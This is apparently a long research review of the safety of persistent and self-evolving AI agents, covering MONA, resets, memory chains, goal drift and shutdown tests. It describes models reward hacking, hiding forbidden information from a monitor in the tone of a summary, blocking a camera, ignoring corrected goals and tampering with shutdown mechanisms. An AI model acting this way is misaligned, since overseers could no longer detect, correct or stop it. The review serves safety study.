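In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each of which does a task and delivers the result. One service might translate, another might design engines, and others might develop and test new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, but no single system would need long-term goals or the ability to rewrite itself.

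Services of this kind have deadlines and budgets that limit how long they run. Drexler argues that they also have no use for self-preservation. Seeking power or resources helps an agent only if its goal extends indefinitely into the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and controlling more computers next year would not improve that sentence, however intelligent the system was.

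Developers can also keep memory apart from the work. A digital system can perform a task without retaining anything from it, and developers can restart it from a saved checkpoint. The learning happens elsewhere. In Drexler's example, self-driving cars don't learn individually. The manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally and tests it before sending it out. If engineers correct each new kind of error promptly, a given car in a fleet of 100,000 has about one chance in 100,000 of being the first to meet it. (That is a comfort only for errors that the rest of the world survives.)

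Drexler also expected efficiency to narrow what each system can do, and wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. But a single language model can both translate and plan a journey, so we can't count on services to lack dangerous abilities. People can still give a broad model a narrow task, a short deadline and few permissions, and Drexler argues that broad knowledge is compatible with a bounded task. But these limits come from how people deploy the model, so whoever controls the deployment can remove them without retraining it.

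The part of the report most relevant to Ellen's argument is Drexler's concession that the services as a whole would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, even if no single service did. This is because people keep useful software, and competition between firms improves the technology. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the word for a plant's growth towards light, and says that the global economy already has them. He denies that they amount to a will, but Ellen's theory doesn't depend on one. Using separate services therefore reduces the danger from a scheming agent, but that doesn't show that a self-sufficient economy of services would stay fit for people to live in.

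Drexler acknowledges other gaps. Services that depend on each other might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. There is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build general agents unless others prevent it.

### Training that rewards only the next step

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by doing something the designers didn't want. It is hardest to detect when it takes several steps that look harmless separately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* by limiting how far into the future an action's rewards count in training.

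At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots,$$

where each $r$ is the reward for one step and $\gamma$, which is at most one, sets how much later rewards count. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It maximises only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such training gives the agent an incentive to influence the present step and its reward, and none to influence later steps. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

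They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards in each comparison.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned more reward than the MONA model but wrote worse programs, judged by better tests that the researchers had held back.

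In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its decisions changed too. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

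The third was a simple game in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game once it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. An agent trained one step at a time scored once and stopped, while agents trained with a long enough horizon blocked the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, which is close to Ellen's worry that correction leaves more room for whatever it can't detect. The loan experiment supports this comparison less than it seems to. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model was already inclined not to mention nationality. If so, the penalty didn't teach it to hide anything. But the experiment shows that rewarding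 the final result can produce a hidden channel between two steps, and that removing this reward can prevent it.

MONA's benefit depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the score its decision received. The model being trained then learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on actual outcomes.

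Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the camera game with small neural networks. In the original researchers' released data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and 0% of the time after training with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best run produced no cheating, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The lack of cheating is little evidence of safety, because Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that can hardly push one box into a hole cannot be expected to block the camera and push in two.

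MONA has limits that matter for a persistent system. It doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, so each step has to be too small to cause a catastrophe. It removes a reward for long schemes, but a model might still pursue one for some other reason, or stumble on the first half of one. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise, such as the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first found baffling and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, where people can still notice and fix most reward hacking.

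MONA limits only what training rewards. An agent trained this way can run for years, remember everything and act anywhere unless someone adds separate limits on those things. Thornley's agents similarly have no set time limit, and they have no preference about when they stop.

### Predictors, tools and a ban on long-term planners

A stricter limit on scope is to build a system that only answers questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, which they call a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system would not pursue goals in the world. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, including work on AI safety, and as a guardrail around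 agents that other people build anyway. For example, it might estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do serious harm, and an ordinary program could block the action if the estimate was too high.

This would remove the motive for self-preservation in the predictor, though not in the agent it guards. The predictor could also become part of an agent. Anyone with access to it could ask which action would most probably make them rich, carry it out, report the result and ask again. This loop would act much like an agent with a goal, even though the predictor itself had none. Today's scaffolds turn language models into agents in much the same way. The safety of a Scientist AI would therefore depend partly on who could query it, how often, and what they could connect to its answers.

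Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, would allow some agents but not the most capable kind. His essay *Keep The Future Human* defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that nobody should build a system with all three until people can guarantee it is secure. He also argues that "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three, could provide nearly everything people want. A program that plays superhuman chess is intelligent but not general. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but can't act is general and fairly intelligent but has little autonomy.

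AI development would cross Aguirre's line well before it produced the machinery that Landry and Ellen describe. A system can be highly autonomous while people still make all its chips, so a world that respected the line would never reach self-sufficiency by that route. But the line doesn't limit how long a system runs. It would forbid an AGI that ran for a single afternoon and permit a chess program that ran for a thousand years, which seems about right, since persistence alone isn't dangerous. The line is harder to apply to systems that have all three properties to some degree, such as a coding agent that works alone for a day and can use a web browser. Such an agent has a good deal of each, and somebody has to decide how much is too much.

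Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus on planning in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argue that an agent with a long-term goal has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control when it has the opportunity, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. Good behaviour in a test with no real chance of escape tells us little about what the agent would do if it had one, but giving it a real chance would make the test itself dangerous. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources for building them.

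The argument applies even to a long-term planner that runs for only one day, because it could use that day to start something that lasts. It doesn't apply to a system that runs for decades but plans only minutes ahead, so a developer who accepted the ban could still use a method like MONA. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a capable planner will follow its incentives. Thorstad's objections to the shutdown theorems apply here too, because an agent that had learned to care about people's wishes might not act on them. Cohen and colleagues could answer that nobody can safely check whether an agent has learned this, which is a reason for caution even if most such agents would turn out well.

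### What resets do over 1,000 runs

Restarting an agent from a checked state combines limits on running time, memory and learning. To see how much this helps, suppose that an agent does 1,000 runs. If it carries changes from each run into the next, drift raises the risk of catastrophe by one in a million each time, so the risk is one in a million in the first run and one in a thousand in the last. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

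$$1 - \prod_{n=1}^{1000}\left(1 - \frac{n}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) \approx 39\%.$$

If every run instead starts from the same checked state, the risk stays at one in a million each time, and the total is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Less frequent resets are also useful, under the same assumptions.

| Reset | Chance of catastrophe in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
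| Never | 39% |
| After every 100 runs | 4.9% |
| After every 10 runs | 0.55% |
| After every run | 0.1% |

Resetting a system stops drift from accumulating, but the chance of at least one catastrophe still grows with each run. If the risk in each run is one in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million runs is 63%, and a popular service might complete that many in a day. To keep the total below 0.1% over a billion runs, the risk in each run would have to be below one in a trillion, and no feasible amount of testing could confirm a risk that low. Resets keep the risk per run constant, so over an unlimited number of runs, failure is still certain eventually.

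The calculation also assumes that the checked state has no undetected fault. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the check missed a fault that raises the risk to one in a thousand per run. If it did, every reset restores the fault. Over 1,000 runs, the total chance of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and most of that risk comes from the possible fault. Beyond a certain point, improving the check reduces the risk more than resetting more often.

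A reset also cannot return the rest of the world to its earlier state. A system state that people checked in 2026 may be a poor fit for the software, laws and other AI systems of 2036. The longer developers keep using the same state, the less they can rely on their original tests of it, but if they replace it, they have to check the new one.

### When bounded runs join up again

The main objection to all this is that bounded runs can add up to an unbounded system. An agent may stop every evening, but if it leaves notes for the next morning, something carries on. If $m_t$ stands for the notes at the start of session $t$ and $x_t$ for whatever the session receives from outside, then

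$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, x_t),$$

where $f$ is the fixed model together with its scaffold. This has the same form as Gumbau Mezquita's rule for programs that rewrite themselves, with notes in place of programs and with outside inputs added. The weights never change, yet the notes may come to hold instructions, habits and plans that nobody tested.

Deleting the notes isn't always enough, because runs can also communicate through shared records. An agent that fixes software reads earlier agents' code, their messages to colleagues and their comments on unfinished work. Putting an expiry date on notes isn't always enough either. If a note includes an instruction to copy it, and later sessions follow that instruction, its contents can survive indefinitely even if no single copy lasts more than a week. Notes that are copied would then outlast notes that aren't, which is Ellen's selection process on a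 small scale.

The loan experiment is in effect two runs joined by a memory file, since the second run sees only the text that the first one writes. A monitor read this text and found almost nothing to penalise, but the ordinary model still passed the forbidden information through it. This is direct evidence that a person or program reading the notes may miss what they carry. However, the researchers designed the task so that using such a channel would be rewarded, and the channel did not appear when training did not reward the first run for the second's success. Developers who want separate runs to stay separate should therefore avoid training the first run on the success of the second.

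Designers can also limit what one session passes to the next. Suppose an agent can leave only a form with ten yes-or-no boxes. There are 1,024 ways to fill it in, so testers can start a session from each of them. If every session is safe whichever form it starts from, a chain of any length is safe, for the same reason that the traffic lights stay safe. But the tests would also have to cover the sessions' other inputs, which is harder. Free text is what makes memory useful, but a page of it has far too many possible contents to test.

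Information can also pass between runs more slowly, through new versions of the software. In Drexler's scheme, each car keeps no memory of its journey, but the manufacturer keeps a record of what the fleet experienced and uses it to develop the next version, so the fleet as a whole learns without limit. Drexler counts this as a safety advantage because developers can test a release before they send it out, which is hard to do with an agent that changes in the middle of a task. He also expects automation to take over more of the development work, leaving people to describe what they want and judge the results. The safety advantage would then last only as long as people judged those results well.

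I think the objection shows that bounded runs don't abolish persistence, but not that they are useless. Between runs, people can inspect what is passed on, discard it or decline to start the next run. In a single continuous process, somebody would have to create such points. Whether a chain of runs becomes dangerous depends on what passes from one run to the next and on whether anyone with the power to stop it is watching. The objection is much stronger for a self-sufficient economy, which nobody can reset.

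### The pull towards longer tasks

Each handoff between runs takes work, because either a person has to read the notes or the system has to rediscover what it found in the last run. Companies therefore have a reason to use longer runs with fewer handoffs as soon as their agents can manage them.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). Since 2024 the figure had doubled about every 89 days. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least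 16 hours", and warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks.

These figures measure an agent's ability, not how long it runs. It may finish a task that would take a person 16 hours in much less time and then stop. Success half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. An agent given three such tasks in a row would complete all three only one time in eight, if its chances on each were independent. The trend still affects how often people check the work. A job that would take a person 160 hours needs 40 hand-overs if the agent works in four-hour pieces, and ten if it works in 16-hour pieces. MONA's safety depends on steps small enough for people to judge, but there is a commercial advantage in making the steps larger.

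Like Hendrycks, Aguirre argues in his essay chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that competition will push organisations to hand control to AI. A chief executive whose rivals use faster AI advisers has to keep up, and because the advice is good, the executive's job gradually becomes clicking "yes, go ahead".

Drexler accepts that competition may push people to hand over tactical decisions, where reaction time matters, as on a battlefield. He disagrees about strategic decisions, arguing that the stakes are higher and speed matters less, so a person can take the AI's advice and still decide. This is plausible for a decision that a board of directors spends a month on, but less convincing if many small decisions, each made too quickly for anyone to review, settle the strategy before the board meets. Some people will also want to buy agents with open-ended goals, such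 as making money, which Drexler admits would be especially difficult to deal with.

There is also some commercial reason to limit how far an agent plans. In the programming experiment, the short-sighted agent wrote better programs, although it scored lower on the reward that both agents were trained on. Customers would prefer the short-sighted agent if they could see that its programs were better, but would buy the other if they saw only the scores.

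### Could law or engineering hold the limits?

A company that limits its own agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, and this is the usual argument for a law that binds both. Keep The Future Human proposes that governments track and cap the computing power developers use for AI, with enforcement through both law and hardware. It also proposes strict liability for developers of highly autonomous and general systems. Aguirre expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry under such caps, because companies would focus on making smaller systems better and more specialised.

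Caps on computing power make large new models harder to build, but they have less effect on how people use existing ones. The same model can run as an agent for an hour or a year. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) suggests measuring how far an agent operates on its own, which is closer to the problem. A regulator who counted the actions between one human decision and the next would notice when human decisions became rare. The count would have to continue across linked runs, because a company could otherwise split a year of unsupervised work into one-hour runs and restart the count each time.

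Engineers can enforce some of the limits without relying on the agent's cooperation. An operator can have a server end each run on schedule, store the weights where the agent can't write to them, and issue passwords that expire with the session. Inspectors can check these arrangements from records, but only for operators they know about. Drexler thinks some unlimited agents would be tolerable if other AI systems had already made the world secure. But if one such agent could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it, enforcement would have to be nearly perfect.

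A limit on planning is much harder to inspect, because no clock or list of permissions shows how far ahead a model plans. In the loan experiment, both agents satisfied the monitor and made decent decisions, so an inspector who read only their summaries could have passed both. The researchers revealed the difference by changing the applicants' nationality and checking how this affected the decisions. They could do this because they already knew what to look for.

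## Experiments on agents that change while they run

Since 2025, several groups have measured how changes that carry over from one run to the next affect an agent's safety. The most sweeping conclusion comes from *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution (learning from their own interactions), complete isolation (no human feedback or other outside correction) and unchanging safety. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another.

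If this were right, it would come close to the contradiction claim for one kind of persistent system. Wang and colleagues support their claim with a proof, experiments on two small systems, and observations from Moltbook.

### The proof

The proof treats safety as closeness to a reference. Imagine a list of every text an agent might write, with a probability for each that shows how often an agent fully in line with human standards would write it. Call this reference distribution $\pi$, and let $P_t$ be the distribution of the texts that the real agents produce and train on in round $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between them:

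$$D(\pi \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\log\frac{\pi(z)}{P_t(z)},$$

where $z$ runs over all possible texts. The gap is zero if the distributions match. If the reference refuses some dangerous request 99% of the time and the agents refuse it only 50% of the time, the gap on that request is about 0.64.

In each round the agents write a batch of texts, perhaps filter it, and train on what remains. Nobody outside adds anything. The agents' new state $\Theta_{t+1}$ can therefore depend on the reference only through their old state $\Theta_t$, and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, applies:

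$$I(\pi;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi;\Theta_t).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one thing by knowing another. Isolated agents can't learn more about human standards than they contained at the start, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover details that the first copy lost.

Wang and colleagues add an argument about sampling to get from "cannot gain" to "loses". Suppose the agents train on 10,000 texts per round, and some safe behaviour, such as declining to give the dose of a rare poison, appears in one text in 10,000. In about 37% of rounds, no text shows the behaviour, since $(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$, and training does nothing to maintain it. The proof assumes that whenever the behaviour and everything similar to it are missing, the behaviour's expected probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder.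 Under this assumption, rare safe behaviour tends to fade and the gap grows.

### What the proof leaves open

The inequality is only an upper bound, so the agents might not lose any information. A system that stores an unaltered copy of its original model, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, keeps all the information about human standards that it started with, however much its working models change. The proof excludes such a system only because it requires every agent to retrain in every round.

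Wang and colleagues recommend something very similar as a remedy. They propose periodically checking the society against its original base model and returning it to an earlier state if it has strayed too far. An isolated system could run this check because it needs no new outside information, but the original model may be unreliable at evaluating unfamiliar behaviour.

Mutual information is also a poor measure of safety, because agents that always did the opposite of what the reference recommends would contain as much information about it as obedient agents. Moreover, mutual information is defined for quantities that could have turned out differently. If human standards are one fixed distribution, the mutual information is zero from the start, and the inequality reduces to zero being no greater than zero. The inequality is informative only if we treat the actual standard as one drawn from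 many possible standards.

The sampling argument assumes that safe behaviour has already become rare, and doesn't show that common safe behaviour will become rare. Sampling can also eliminate rare unsafe behaviour in the same way. The gap between the agents' output and the reference grows even if the agents narrow their output to a few harmless sentences, because the reference contains many other safe texts. For example, an agent that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would be very far from the reference without hurting anyone. Accordingly, the formal corollary is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation, although the abstract calls the combination impossible.

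Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, describing safety as an ordered state that decays without outside energy. But they also count an agent stuck repeating one sentence as a failure, even though its output is highly ordered.

The result also applies only to isolated systems, as the paper acknowledges. A system with outside verifiers, people who review samples, or fresh data from the real world isn't isolated. Even Landry and Ellen's machine economy might not be isolated in this sense, because it could learn what harms people by observing them. The inequality doesn't address whether the economy would act on that knowledge.

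### Two closed systems and a network of agents

Wang and colleagues built two isolated systems from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and ran each for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner agent wrote questions, a solver agent trained on them, and the questioner learned from the solver's results. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in a memory.

The researchers tested both systems every round with 50 harmful requests and an automated attack that searches for wording that makes a model comply. A second model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). In the questioner–solver system, the score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. Attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on, though the increase was slower in the memory system. Both systems got worse at TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat common falsehoods. The memory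 system declined more steeply on this test.

The rise in the score fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't show that isolation caused it, because it compares two isolated systems and has none that received outside feedback. The agents also gave fairly harmful answers under attack before they had evolved, with a starting score of 3.6. Twenty rounds are too few to show where the trend leads. The score would reach the maximum of 5 after another 36 rounds if it kept rising at the same rate, but it would never pass 4.6 if the rise halved every 20 rounds.

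In the observations from Moltbook, one agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined and began to write its doctrine. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, agents added details to the plan and called it hypothetical analysis. One agent posted an API key, a password that programs use. Another replied to a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same irrelevant compliment about software architecture several times. A third proposed replacing English with 256 logical symbols to save words, and others suggested extensions.

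These cases show that agents may encourage each other where a single agent would be expected to refuse. They don't show that the agents became less safe over time, because that would require testing the same agents early and late. Some aren't clearly failures. Crustafarianism may have been role-play, and agents who saw the leaked key warned others not to use it and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues describe Moltbook as closed, but they attribute the call to overthrow humanity to "a user" and don't establish how much people influenced the rest.

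### Agents under pressure to change their goal

Researchers can study goal drift in a more controlled way by giving an agent a goal and then exposing it to influences that favour a different one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented a quarter of trading, in which the agent could buy and sell shares. The agent also received news about more profitable rivals and e-mails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which directly ordered it to change its goal.

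The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. An agent that invested 80% in suitable companies without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

Arike and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), with 20 runs in each condition. Over 30 steps, agents told to maximise profit but pressed to cut emissions drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. When the goals were swapped, they drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, and to ignore the other completely, nearly eliminated the drift.

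It was less effective in a harder test. Agents whose real goal was low emissions first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a means to that goal, then notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept some shares that it should have sold.

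To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions couldn't explain much of the drift. When the researchers instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's own replies with random text, the more of these replies the agents saw, the worse they did. Apparently, agents tend to continue whatever pattern their record contains. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

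In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. Drift under this kind of pressure largely disappeared within a couple of generations of models, so it is not a fixed property of language-model agents.

But the newer models could still catch it from an older one. When they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already led astray for 30 steps, several carried on in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and after a long version of the switching test only GPT-5.1 did. A new version of a system may therefore inherit its predecessor's drift through the records, even if it would never have drifted by itself. (Some of this may be confusion about the task. GPT-5-mini became reliable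 only when the instructions stated that it should also reinvest money tied up in existing shares.)

Menon and colleagues also let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximising profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The agents that carried on had kept their first goal but failed to accept a correction, which could be more dangerous than drift in a system that people mean to supervise for years. The pattern of their earlier actions may have been enough to keep them pursuing profit, and nothing suggests that they wanted to protect the old goal.

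These were all simulations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real working sessions, mostly in software engineering, that people had donated. At various points they copied a session, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question couldn't affect the original. After hours of debugging, a model that normally denies having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

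This shift often appeared by the earliest point Ding and colleagues measured, then persisted without growing. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected style restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. A change of tone isn't a change of goal, so the study provides little direct evidence about safety. But it does show that a long session can change an agent without the change continuing to grow.

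### Agents that rewrite their own parts

The agents' weights stayed the same in the investment and coding-session studies. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow to do a task).

To study how changes to a model's weights affect safety, Shao and colleagues tested models that had set themselves coding problems and trained on their own solutions. All of these models did worse on standard safety tests after the training. When the researchers ran the same procedure on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. They found that this kind of decline can happen even when the training data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

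Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Since the model had not changed, deleting the strategies would restore the original refusal rate, but it would also return the agent's skill at the job to its original level.

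Change through memory can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds and then got much worse at round 60. Its log showed that it had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An auditor who tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. (Each test used only ten questions, so the timing is approximate.)

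The workflow experiment is the closest to Ellen's account of selection. A program tried different workflows for coding tasks over 20 iterations, and Shao and colleagues kept the one that performed best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three solutions and combined or chose between them. It tended to favour more detailed solutions, which were also more harmful when the request was for malicious software. Nobody had selected for harm, but it accompanied the detail that the program did select for.

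That supports the early steps in Petillo's argument, on a very small scale. It doesn't support his fifth step, that no system can exert enough control to stop the process, because the selection rule in this experiment didn't include safety. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, suggest adding security checks to the rule that decides which changes a system keeps. They also point out that persistent change isn't necessarily unsafe and that losing an ability isn't by itself a safety failure.

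Shao and colleagues' results on tools are weaker evidence of change. Agents that created a tool in one task and reused it in another did so unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but there was no earlier, safer state to compare this with. The agents may have been bad at computer security from the start.

Simple repairs helped, though none restored the original level of safety:

- Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.
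- Extra safety training after one model's self-training raised its score from 59.5% to 62.75%.
- A safety instruction at the step that chose between solutions raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

Later work has mostly also found that evolved agents are less safe. *SEABench* (2026) gave 3,435 test tasks to agents that had evolved and to agents that had not. The evolved agents failed on safety in 32% of attempts and the others in 24%. Only the evolved agent failed on 514 tasks, and only the unevolved one failed on 242. Self-evolution may therefore have made some behaviour safer, although part of both counts must be due to chance, because an agent's answers vary from run to run.

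*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) offers a more hopeful result. It studies agents that complete a task by unsafe means and save the method as a reusable skill. It reports that a set of safeguards called SafeEvolve stops such skills from spreading, and that a variant does so while keeping the agents nearly as useful as unprotected ones. If other groups confirm this, agents could improve themselves by saving skills without losing much safety or usefulness.

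### Undoing a visible change

Someone who notices that an agent has changed for the worse will probably try to reverse the change they can see. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether that is enough. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description that called for careful reasoning and attention to uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

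A larger model scored the agent's answers to five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security patch when information was missing.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

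The edit had raised the decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the reversal, a ratio of 0.68. Anyone who checked only the self-description would have concluded that the agent had fully reverted.

Tallam presents this as a proof of concept, and five questions put to one model can't support a much stronger claim. Whether the agent did anything wrong is also debatable, because it gave users the fast, confident answers that, according to its memories, they liked.

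A pilot study, meant to be more objective, used 240 answers from two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This time the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the test, and Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer. After the reversal, one model's answers were on average still 78% as far away as they had been with both the edited description and the memories. For the other model, the figure was 80%.

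But an edited description without any memories moved the answers about as far as the restored description with memories did. So the memories may have preserved the earlier change, or the models may give noticeably different answers whenever anything in their context changes. Tallam says the pilot's results can't settle which explanation is right. The comparison also treats the distance from the original agent's answer to itself as zero, so it doesn't measure how much two answers from the same unaltered agent would differ.

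The pilot didn't test restoring the description and clearing the memories together. If the model's weights are fixed, doing both would recreate its original input exactly, and its old behaviour would return apart from random variation. Tallam's results are therefore a reason to undo every change, not just the visible one. They aren't evidence that agents reach a point of no return, though an agent might reach one if its weights had also changed and nobody had kept the old ones.

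### Whether the decline levels off

The theories of Landry and Ellen and of Wang and colleagues concern the long run, so whether a decline in safety continues or levels off matters more than its size. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families as they trained themselves. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps and had levelled off at around 70–75% by step 500.

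The paper predicts that longer training would probably cause further collapse. That may be right, but its curves flatten out, which fits a permanent floor at least as well. Even with a floor, the models would not be safe. A system that kept complying with over a quarter of harmful requests would have roughly the same chance of causing a catastrophe in each period, if even a tiny share of those requests could lead to one.

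More rounds would help to settle the shape of the curve for a particular design, but they couldn't show that every design must decline, because the agents in these experiments were mostly improving at some task under rules that didn't reward staying safe. Nearly all of the studies also count a bad answer as a failure, and killing everyone would take far more than a bad answer. The studies do show that agents often become less safe when people let them change without protecting their safety, and that this can happen within a few rounds.

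Most of these experiments also don't test whether an agent can still learn from correction after modifying itself, which a persistent system would need to do. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls this being "teachable". An agent can lose this ability and still pass behavioural tests, so testers could give it the same corrections before and after it modifies itself and compare the effects. Shao and colleagues applied their repairs only after the agents had changed, so the partial recovery doesn't show whether those agents had become harder to correct.

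## Shutdown in tests and in practice

An agent that has become less safe does limited harm if people can still stop it. Researchers have tested whether current models stop when told to, and in 2026 OpenAI had to stop several of its own systems.

### Orders to stop, given 63,000 times

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish put the shutdown mechanism inside the environment where the model was working, so the model could tamper with it. They report that some models did so to complete an unfinished task.

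*ShutdownMod* tests something simpler, whether an agent stops when asked. The researchers take a record of an agent's work, cut it off at some point, add a request to stop and see what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers count it as a failure if the model postpones, refuses or just issues its next command. They block that command so that it never runs.

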